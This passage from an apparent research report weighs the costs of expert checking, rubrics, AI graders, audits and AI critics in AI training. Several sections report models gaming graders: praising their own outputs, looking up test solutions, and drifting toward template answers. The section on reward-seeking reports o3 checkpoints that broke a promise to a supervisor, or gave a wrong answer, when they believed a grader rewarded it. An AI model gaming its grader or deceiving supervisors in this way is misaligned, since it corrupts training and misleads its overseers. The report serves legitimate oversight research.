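where f is the share of tasks with a flaw, L is the loss from each flaw that nobody catches, c is the share of flaws this checker could ever find, and τ is the time they need to find about 63% of those. With c = 0.6 and τ = 1 hour, the answer is about 45 minutes. If compute per task rises tenfold to $24,000, the best length rises to about three hours, four times as long. Each further tenfold rise adds another 2.3 hours. Checking time should therefore grow with compute, but much more slowly than in proportion.

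The loss from a flaw can be much greater than the wasted compute. A medical task that rewards dangerous advice may make the model worse, and the laboratory may not find out until patients have used the model. If preventing such a flaw were worth $50,000, the best check would last about three hours and 50 minutes. This is a strong reason to spend more on checking medical tasks than on checking tasks where mistakes do little harm, whatever the compute costs.

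Checking is harder to justify when flaws are hard to find. Suppose all the flaws are wrong premises and the checker can find only half of them, with τ = 3 hours. Checking then pays for itself only if each missed flaw costs the laboratory more than $4,050. If each one wastes only $2,400 of compute, checking is not worthwhile. A laboratory that counted only its own compute would therefore skip the slow checks that find the most serious mistakes.

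These calculations apply to finding flaws in finished tasks. Mechanize also argues for writing better tasks, since a carefully built task can teach the model something that a cheap one cannot. The value of each extra day may fall much more slowly for someone writing a task than for someone checking it.

### More tasks or longer checks

A laboratory with a fixed number of expert hours also has to decide how many tasks to spread them over. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured what a model gains from more variety and from more practice. They trained models on mathematics, programming, web browsing and other work with software, and separately varied the number of simulated environments, tasks, and rollouts per task. As their measure of loss, they used the negative logarithm of the model's success rate. For each input, they fitted a curve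 of the form

L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the amount of the input and L∞ is the loss that remains however much of it the laboratory adds. A larger α means that the loss falls faster.

For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts per task. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the loss above L∞, compared with about 16% for doubling tasks and 7% for doubling rollouts per task. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that He and colleagues tried. They also found that new tasks helped very little when there were few environments.

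These results favour spending on more varied tasks over running the model more times on the same ones. But the largest model He and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, while the larger of Xiaomi's two models has about a trillion. He and colleagues also didn't vary how carefully the tasks were checked, so we can't tell from their experiment whether an expert hour is better spent on a new task or an existing one.

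Adding tasks leaves less time to check each one. Doubling the $100 million case to 200,000 tasks would cut each check from 111 minutes to 56, and the money for writing each task from $500 to $250. Suppose again that 20% of tasks are flawed and that two checkers with unrelated blind spots examine each one. With the previous section's illustrative catch rates, they would miss about 4,900 flawed tasks in a set of 100,000 and about 16,300 in a set of 200,000, more than three times as many. The flaw rate might also rise, because writers would have half as much time for each task.

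## How one expert hour is reused across many model outputs

A laboratory can't pay people to read 32 million rollouts, so it records expert judgement in a reward model, reference answer, test suite or rubric that a machine can apply many times. These four forms differ in how many outputs one judgement can cover and in how they fail.

### Four ways to store a judgement

Training a reward model reuses an expert's judgement most widely. When a physician prefers an answer that tells a patient on warfarin to call her clinic, that choice adjusts a model that will later score answers on other subjects, including insulin, contracts and poetry. However, the model's scores are hard to interpret and may partly reward length.

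A reference answer covers a single question. If the question has one right answer, such as a number, a program can compare each rollout with it. For open questions, an AI grader scores each rollout against the reference, but it has to decide what matters. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tried this kind of grading when training models to describe images. The smaller models learned to praise their own descriptions instead of describing the picture. After this training, one model's captions beat those of its untrained version only 7.8% of the time.

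A test suite checks a program by running it, at almost no cost per run. But a model can look up the solution instead of working it out, as Xiaomi's did with a newer version of pytest. One founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against such tricks takes "many many iterations", so a test suite still takes expert time after it is written. Similarly, checking only the final answer to a maths problem would let spurious reasoning steps through. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such steps.

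A rubric also covers one question, but it divides the expert's judgement into parts that other people can read and correct. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a test suite or an exact answer is a rubric with one criterion.

### One rubric and 320 rollouts

The warfarin rubric's score was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, use a more general version to grade AI agents that write research reports:

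score = (sum of wᵢ × mᵢ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, between −5 and 5, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe errors, so an answer loses points for containing them.

Suppose the physician changes the last line of the warfarin rubric to "recommends a substitute that is unsafe with her kidney disease" and gives it a weight of −1.0. The positive weights now total 3.7, so Answer A, the dangerous one, gets 3.7 − 1.0 = 2.7 points. Answer B, which leaves out two lesser points, also gets 2.7, so both score 0.73. A penalty as heavy as the most important item on the list is therefore not enough to put the safe answer ahead. A weight of −2.0 would be enough, because it lowers Answer A's score to 0.46.

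If a physician spends an hour writing a rubric for one question, the rubric costs $270. The model then attempts the question 64 times in each of five training runs, producing 320 rollouts. An AI grader checks each rollout against the rubric's six criteria, for a total of 1,920 verdicts. Spread across the rollouts, the physician's hour comes to about 11 seconds, or 84 cents, per rollout. If the physician instead read every rollout for five minutes, the work would take nearly 27 hours and cost $7,200.

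The grader will get some verdicts wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several graders with the majority vote of three leading models on medical criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the vote on 92.1% of verdicts, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. At those rates, GPT-OSS-120B would get about 152 of the 1,920 verdicts wrong, and GPT-4o-mini about 328.

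Consistent grading errors do the most harm. Suppose the grader counts "call your doctor if you notice bleeding" as meeting the criterion "tells her to call the prescriber before the first dose". Every answer with that phrase then wrongly gets a full point, and training will make the phrase more common.

Reuse also repeats the expert's mistakes. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics gives 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, the dose in the reference answer. If that dose were wrong for the patient, the grader would mark down every rollout that recommended the right one.

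### The hours behind expert rubrics

ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt and 65 minutes per criterion. One person drafted each prompt and rubric, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third reviewed them independently. At $135 an hour, each prompt would cost a lab about $3,700. Sharma and colleagues used people with strong scientific or technical backgrounds who chose topics they knew. Specialists in each subject would probably have cost more.

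Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent far less time on each rubric in *ClinAlign*. Their team, led by the Chinese company Ant Group, had GPT-5.1 draft 7,034 medical rubrics for 111 physicians to correct. The physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, or about $15,000 in total. At $270 an hour, the same hours would have cost about $171,000.

The 632 hours come to only 5.4 minutes per rubric, and five physicians worked on each one. Three chose between two answers to the question, a fourth suggested changes to the draft rubric, and a fifth audited those changes. If the last two disagreed, they went another round, and rubrics needed 1.34 rounds on average. If the 632 hours cover all of this work, a physician spent about a minute on each reading, which is enough to notice an odd criterion but not to look up a guideline.

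The table also includes the rubrics for AI-written patient notes that Shah and colleagues studied. The last column shows the expert time divided across 320 rollouts.

| Rubrics | Expert hours | Number of rubrics | Time per rubric | Expert time per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 632 | 7,034 | 5.4 minutes | 1 second |
| Shah and colleagues | 919 | 3,108 | 17.7 minutes | 3 seconds |
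| Sharma and colleagues | 2,800 | 101 | 28 hours | 5 minutes 12 seconds |

These rates allow only a guess at how many expert hours went into OpenAI's HealthBench, whose rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. The criteria would have taken 2,800 hours at the pace of Shah and colleagues' clinicians, who needed about three and a half minutes for each, and 52,000 hours at the pace of ResearchRubrics.

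Physicians also graded model answers for HealthBench to show how far an AI grader could be trusted with the rubrics. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), they produced 60,896 grades for 29,511 answers, using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. At a minute per grade, that would take another 1,000 hours.

### What the expert adds to training

Gunjal and colleagues compared different ways to use the same expert material. They trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

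| Training method | Score on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Model imitates the expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI grader gives a mark out of ten, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| AI grader compares the rollout with the expert answer | 31.7% |
| AI grader uses a rubric that a model wrote without the expert answer | 32.0% |
| AI grader uses the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI grader uses a rubric that a model wrote from the expert answer | 35.9% |

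An expert answer was much more useful as the basis for a rubric than as an example to imitate. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from the expert answer. A laboratory might therefore save money by asking a physician for one good answer and having a model turn it into criteria. In all three rubric conditions, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than adding up fixed weights, although it makes the score harder to explain.

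Lyu and colleagues measured what the physicians' corrections added. Their small model scored 5.2% on the hardest HealthBench questions before training, 21.2% after training with the AI-drafted rubrics, and 22.9% after training with the corrected ones. The corrections raised the score more on the whole benchmark, from 46.9% to 51.0%. But GPT-5.1 wrote the drafts knowing which answer most of the three physicians preferred, so the 1.7-point gain on the hard questions understates the physicians' total contribution.

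The team then extended the same work to more questions by grouping recurring criteria into 119 principles, such as telling the patient when to seek emergency care. Physicians refined the principles, and GPT-5.1 used them to write rubrics for 16,872 new questions. With these added, the model reached 27.2% on the hard questions. The original 632 hours now covered almost 24,000 questions, or about a minute and a half each, not counting the time physicians spent on the principles.

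Models are less reliable at rewriting what an expert has already worded well. When Sharma and colleagues had a model add detail to their criteria, agreement between AI graders and people fell by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement slightly. The added detail probably shifted the emphasis of criteria that had been precise.

All the training results above rely on HealthBench, which also uses an AI grader to apply a rubric, so a model that had learned to satisfy rubrics without giving better advice could still score well.

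### Clinicians' rubrics compared with a model's

Shah and colleagues asked whether model-written rubrics could replace clinician-written ones when a company compares versions of a product. They studied Hyperscribe, which listens to a medical appointment and updates the patient's record. Its maker, Canvas Medical, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

Twenty clinicians worked for 919 hours over five months. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes that Hyperscribe had produced, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, sometimes starting from a ready-made draft. An AI grader used the rubric to score the best and worst notes three times each. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

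This is a cheap and fairly strict test of whether a machine can apply what the clinician meant. Only about half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. By the study's count, 3,108 were accepted, at 17.7 minutes of clinician time each, which comes to $29.50 at $100 an hour or $80 at $270 an hour. The main analysis used 1,646 of these, two for each of 823 cases, so each rubric used took 34 minutes of clinician time.

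OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric per case for $0.02. To compare the two sources, the researchers used each rubric to rank ten notes on the same case, and repeated this for seven versions of Hyperscribe. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means the rankings agree on 71% of pairs.

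| Versions of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | Clinician's and model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the last three versions, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did, partly because clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other than before. As the notes improved, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and it is hard to rank ten notes that are all good. But agreement between the model's rubrics and the clinicians' rose slightly over the same period, which can't be explained only by the scores being so close together.

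Other features of the study make the agreement look better than it might be elsewhere. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the existing record. Clinicians' rubrics had a median of five criteria, so a large part of any two rubrics was nearly the same. One AI grader applied them all, and any bias it had toward a certain style would make the rankings more alike. The model's rubrics never had to pass the test with the best and worst notes.

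The study also covers a fairly easy kind of judgement. The rubrics check whether a note faithfully records an appointment, which a model can do by comparing two texts. Deciding whether the treatment was right would take more medical knowledge. Two cents is still a very good price for routine comparisons of software versions, and Shah and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping some rubrics written by clinicians as a standard for checking the model's.

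But nobody was training Hyperscribe to score well on these rubrics. In reinforcement learning, each update makes the answers that the grader scores highest more likely, and a rubric that ranks ordinary answers correctly may misrank those.

### Failures the author did not foresee

An expert writing a rubric can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer might go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria from medical and scientific rubrics that models had written for training. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or checking that a statement was true. The human-written rubrics in HealthBench were similar, with about 76% of the weight for including things.

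This imbalance changed what a model learned when Mahmoud and colleagues trained it on medical questions, using the more accurate of their graders. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred its earlier answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

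The grader had mostly applied the rubric correctly, so a better grader could not have prevented this. These judges were AI models too, and physicians might have weighed length against completeness differently, but they would probably not want less accurate answers.

Longer rubrics are only a partial solution. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark built by physicians, settled on about 30 criteria after finding that short rubrics missed the core of a case and very long ones scattered the grading over minor details. Thirty criteria can cover the dangers a physician expects in the warfarin case, but a model may recommend a substitute drug that the physician never considered.

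### Training against a fixed grader

Researchers had already seen this problem with reward models. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained against one reward model and measured the results with a second, which stood in for the true goal. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that optimising against the first model beyond a certain point lowered the score on the second.

A score reflects both the quality of an answer and the grader's errors. At first, improving the answers is the easiest way to score higher, but later gains come increasingly from the errors. Suppose one rollout in 64 contains a phrase that the grader overrates, and each round of training doubles the odds of the phrase. After six rounds, about half of all rollouts contain it.

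*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with rubrics. A model was trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs at least 20 times as much per token, also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheaper grader's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

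A cheap grader that was too generous would give higher scores throughout, but it would not make the stronger grader's scores fall. The stronger grader's own errors could change, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and found that the model had drifted towards repetitive, template-like responses.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the apparent progress was false. Each time the training grader credited a criterion that the model being trained had not met before, they had the three leading models check the credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Paying for a better grader therefore removed most but not all of the false credit.

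Both graders mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they read in claims the answer never made, or when the answer offered something merely related. For example, a grader might accept "have regular blood tests" for the criterion "recommends a clotting test within days". Experts can reduce these errors by splitting compound criteria into separate items, but this takes more of their time.

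Training with a flawed grader can leave a model worse than it was before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in a grader, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. A model's HealthBench score started at 42.8%, rose to 47.4% after training with a clean grader, and fell to 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus instead.

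The models exploited six of the eight planted weaknesses. They picked up the rewarded habit within about 120 steps when it was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, but took more than 450 steps when it was clearly less common in good answers. A short trial run can therefore miss a weakness that models will exploit in a full training run.

As a cheap partial remedy, Yang and colleagues propose ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. With half the criteria dropped, the average science score late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, though it still fell 16 points from its peak. RubricArmor instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

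### Models that learn to please the grader

In all these cases a model could find a loophole by trial and error, but a model that understands it has a grader might look for one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training encourages this. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

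The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two. The researchers then put each copy in a situation where it promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could not finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
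|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. On coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew during training. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a late version was asked to name a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing a stray note suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers.

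Released models receive safety training, so these rates don't describe how the released o3 behaves. The result still matters for rubrics because a model like this can work out what graders usually credit and supply it, even on a question whose rubric it has never seen, without learning each grader's weaknesses separately. An expert who reads only its graded answers also learns little about what it would do when it believes nobody is grading.

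### Why experts have to review again

A physician writes a rubric with certain answers in mind, usually those of an earlier model. By step 400 of training, the model gives different answers, and the highest-scoring ones are the most likely to contain flaws that the rubric and the grader miss. These flaws don't show up in the score because it comes from the same rubric. Someone has to read the high-scoring answers, find out why they scored well, correct the rubric, and repeat the review after more training.

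Having physicians check high-scoring answers for new problems can cost as much as writing the rubrics. Suppose a new kind of dangerous advice appears in 5% of high-scoring medical answers, and a physician who spends an hour on an answer catches it 38% of the time, the same rate as the illustrative checker used earlier. Each check then has a 1.9% chance of finding the problem. The laboratory would need about 156 checks for a 95% chance of finding it at least once, which would cost $42,000 at $270 an hour. Repeating this every 100 steps in a 600-step run would take 936 hours, slightly more than Shah and colleagues' clinicians spent on all 3,108 rubrics.

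The laboratory can save some of this time by choosing carefully which answers physicians see and by using automatic warnings. A stronger AI grader can show that quality has stopped rising, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second grader. They measured how much less likely the model was to produce a rubric-guided answer when it couldn't see the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models rated the answers highest.

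A laboratory can use such warnings to decide when to stop training, but an expert still has to identify the criterion missing from the rubric. If the model has started recommending a drug that is unsafe for people with kidney disease, a physician may need an hour to recognise the danger and a few minutes to add a line to the rubric. The next model will be trained with the corrected rubric but may exploit a different gap in it, so the laboratory has to pay for another review.

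## Choosing which outputs experts examine, and helping them with AI

Experts can read only a tiny share of what a model produces in training. In the earlier example, a $100 million budget bought about 370,000 hours of checking for runs that produced 32 million rollouts. A laboratory can pick outputs for experts at random, send them the outputs most likely to be wrong, or have an AI system point out possible flaws before the experts start.

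### What a random audit can find

Suppose a share f of outputs has a flaw, and a check finds a flaw that is present with probability p. Each randomly chosen output then has a chance fp of producing a finding, and the chance that n checks produce at least one is

1 − (1 − fp)^n

If 1% of outputs are flawed and an hour-long check catches 38% of flaws, as on the illustrative catch-rate curve, fp is 0.0038. For a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw, the laboratory needs

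n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0038) ≈ 790

checks, which cost about $107,000 at $135 an hour. Real checkers may do worse than 38%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. At 25%, the audit would need about 1,200 checks.

If experts spent an hour checking each of 300 outputs and found no flaws, a laboratory that assumed they catch every flaw would conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs were flawed. If the experts catch only 38% of flaws, the same result rules out only flaw rates above 2.6%.

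Five-minute checks catch 4.8% of flaws on the same curve, so the laboratory would need about 6,240 of them. These would take 520 hours in total, a third less than the one-hour checks. This advantage depends on the expert being able to find flaws from the first minute. The last two columns of the table assume that the expert has to read for 20 minutes before finding anything.

| Length of check | Checks needed | Hours needed | Checks needed, with reading | Hours needed, with reading |
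|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6,240 | 520 | no number is enough | – |
| 30 minutes | 1,270 | 630 | 3,250 | 1,630 |
| 1 hour | 790 | 790 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 2 hours | 580 | 1,150 | 610 | 1,230 |

With the reading time, one-hour checks become the cheapest in the table.

The formula also assumes that the checker has an independent chance of catching each flawed output, but models tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model recommends nitrofurantoin to people with kidney disease in 1% of its medical answers. A physician who doesn't know the danger is as likely to approve the hundredth such answer as the first. For the illustrative checker, 40% of flaws are impossible to find. If the repeated mistake is one of those, no number of checks will reveal it, but if it is one of the other 60%, about 470 one-hour checks are enough. Dividing an audit among several experts with different training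 is therefore safer than giving it all to one.

To monitor its contractors, OpenAI had a more experienced person review a random selection of their tasks, covering 14% of the median contractor's work (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). At that rate, someone who completed 50 tasks would have seven reviewed. If half of this person's tasks were flawed and reviewers caught 38% of the flawed tasks they checked, the chance of finding at least one would be 77%. If only 5% were flawed, it would be 13%. Audits of this size can identify careless workers but will usually miss the occasional mistakes of good ones.

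### Sending people the uncertain items

An AI system can judge the easy items and leave the hard ones to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. Their AI system searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They sampled 50 verdicts per sentence, discarded badly formatted ones, and measured confidence as the share of the remaining verdicts that agreed with the majority. Crowdworkers with no particular skill in fact-checking rated the same sentences.

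The AI system was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the crowd's majority vote about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, the crowd was right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences and the system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and people had to rate only 15% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones could be smaller.

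The gain was modest because the AI system was confident in many of its wrong verdicts. The reported percentages imply about 236 mistakes, of which 111 were among the 280 sentences the system was uncertain about and 125 were among the other 1,638. Even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. About one in 13 of the confident verdicts was wrong, and nobody would have reviewed those verdicts. A laboratory that routes items by confidence still needs to audit a random sample of the items it doesn't send to people.

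Other methods look for likely mistakes in labels that an AI system has already produced. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on an AI system's preference labels, then using its scores to find groups of probably mislabelled examples for people to correct. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model criticises the labels and people fix the suspicious ones. If 15% of the labels are wrong, people would ideally correct exactly that 15%, but the critic misses some mistakes, so the paper recommends paying for somewhat more corrections. A 10% buffer nearly removed the resulting loss of performance in four of six datasets.

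*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that AI labelling guided by human judgements agreed with a set of reference labels more often than either people or AI alone. But the reference labels also came from people, and even trained annotators often couldn't decide which of two answers was better. Higher agreement with these labels therefore doesn't show that a specialist would find fewer errors.

Disagreement between raters is another sign that an item needs an expert. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. A domain expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the 120, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous, so most disagreements were over comments that had divided the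 crowd. Crowd disagreement would be a less reliable sign in medicine, where laypeople can easily all be wrong about a dose.

A plausible rule for choosing items can also be useless. Hakimi and colleagues tried four methods of picking the most informative comments for labelling, such as those a classifier was least sure about. None reliably produced a better classifier than random selection did. Choosing labels to train a classifier is a different problem from finding flawed outputs, but a laboratory can test its own rule the same way, by comparing the flaws experts find in the chosen items with those they find in a random sample.

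### What a fixed budget buys

Routing makes sense only if human labels are worth their price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested this for preference data by spending equal amounts on human and AI-generated examples, each a pair of answers with the better one labeled. They estimated the cost of a human example at $1.30, based on crowdworker pay in a 2022 project, and measured the cost of an AI-generated one at about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 would buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 AI-generated ones.

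Researchers trained three models using data budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, plus a $13,000 budget for human data only. Human data never outperformed AI-generated data at the same cost. AI-generated data gave most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. At $13,000, human data beat the best result from AI-generated data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but for none of them on summaries. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds generally worked less well than using the better kind alone.

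Human datasets also varied a lot in quality. One consisted of preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores, and training on it made the models worse.

The study is weak evidence about expert checking. It is better evidence that laboratories shouldn't spend money on quick, ordinary preference votes. At $135 an hour, $1.30 buys 35 seconds of an expert's time, while the 109-minute reviews in GDPval would each cost 188 times as much. The three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. An AI judge decided which answers were better, and it might not have rewarded a correction that only a specialist would notice. Banerjee and colleagues also didn't test whether a small number of human labels, aimed at the AI system's mistakes, would help.

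Hakimi and colleagues found something similar. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each and AI labels about a tenth of a cent. A classifier trained on nearly 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 did better than one trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The human labels in this study also came from crowd workers, and each judgement took seconds.

### More items or more checkers

A laboratory with 1,000 expert hours could have one expert check each of 1,000 outputs for an hour, or two experts check each of 500. If 5% of outputs are flawed and each check catches 38% of flaws, experts would find 19 of the 50 flaws in the 1,000 outputs under the first plan. Under the second, they would find 62% of the 25 flaws in the 500 outputs, or about 15, if the two experts checking each output miss flaws independently. Experts find more under the first plan because no expert spends time on a flaw that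 another has already found.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for datasets in which several people label the same item. In all 15 budget conditions, spreading a fixed number of labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items. A second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first extra one.

However, a second checker can show how much the first one missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. Suppose two experts separately check the same 1,000 outputs, each finds 19 flaws, and seven of the flaws are the same. The estimated total is

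19 × 19 / 7 ≈ 52

which is close to the true 50. If the two experts share the same blind spots, the estimate is too low. Suppose neither can ever find 20 of the 50 flaws. Each still finds 19, but now about 12 are the same, and the formula gives an estimate of 30. Pairing experts from different backgrounds makes this error smaller. A laboratory could use two checkers on a modest sample to estimate its miss rate and one checker everywhere else.

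Extra opinions are more useful when single judgements are often wrong. Jain and colleagues gave crowdworkers evidence for the sentences the AI system had low confidence in. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote 84.5%.

Some comparisons between models need many more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters it takes to tell reliably whether one model is better than another. Once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number per item rose from 9 to 20 in a dataset on toxic language and from 40 to 100 in one on the safety of chatbot conversations. People legitimately differ on such questions, so the raters have to represent a range of opinion, whereas for a task like checking a dose, a second physician's opinion is far more useful than a twentieth.

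Adding raters to a large panel helps little if they follow different rules. In image annotation, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports clear diminishing returns beyond six to eight raters, and lower agreement when a panel contained two groups with opposing conventions. In that case, a laboratory with eight raters would gain more from clarifying its instructions than from hiring a ninth.

### CriticGPT

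OpenAI was an early user of AI critics in the data work behind ChatGPT. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on possible problems in an answer. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT.

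CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. At $135 an hour, a 50-minute critique would cost $113. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

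Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, but CriticGPT also reported more false problems and more trivial ones than the contractors did. Contractors who started from its critique covered more real problems than those working alone, and reported fewer false ones than CriticGPT did. But they mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own, and the combined critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's.

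OpenAI also tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially because of the problem. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. OpenAI therefore needed about four reviews to find a bad answer with the critic and about 17 without it. The comparison did not separate the effect of the critic selecting the answers from the effect of it telling reviewers what to look for. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false criticism.

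Help from an early critic made no significant difference in a harder test. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, and couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution.

### What newer AI reviewers catch

Recent systems find many more flaws, at least when researchers have planted them. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This fits the earlier tax example, in which every statement was correct but the answer left out a deadline.

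How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the system. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems on astrophysics and machine learning papers containing errors of varying severity. Leading systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while some open models caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

Pooling works only if the systems make different mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Litvak's systems overlapped less, so adding one raised the total more. A laboratory should therefore choose critics by the flaws they add to the pool, even if another system has a better score on its own.

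A high catch rate is less useful if most of the flags are false. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that caught 60% of 90 planted errors. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 of them (83%).

Models have scored much lower on real errors than on planted ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of 91 errors in papers whose authors had confirmed them. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and no more than 6.1% of any model's flags were correct. Newer models would probably do better, and some of the "false" flags may have been errors that nobody had confirmed. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so high scores on them are weak evidence about what a critic would catch in training data.

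### What it costs to verify a criticism

Someone has to decide whether each flag is correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers from Nature and its sister journals. That is about nine and a half minutes per criticism, or $21 at $135 an hour. At that rate, confirming one real error costs about $26 if 83% of flags are correct and about $350 if 6.1% are.

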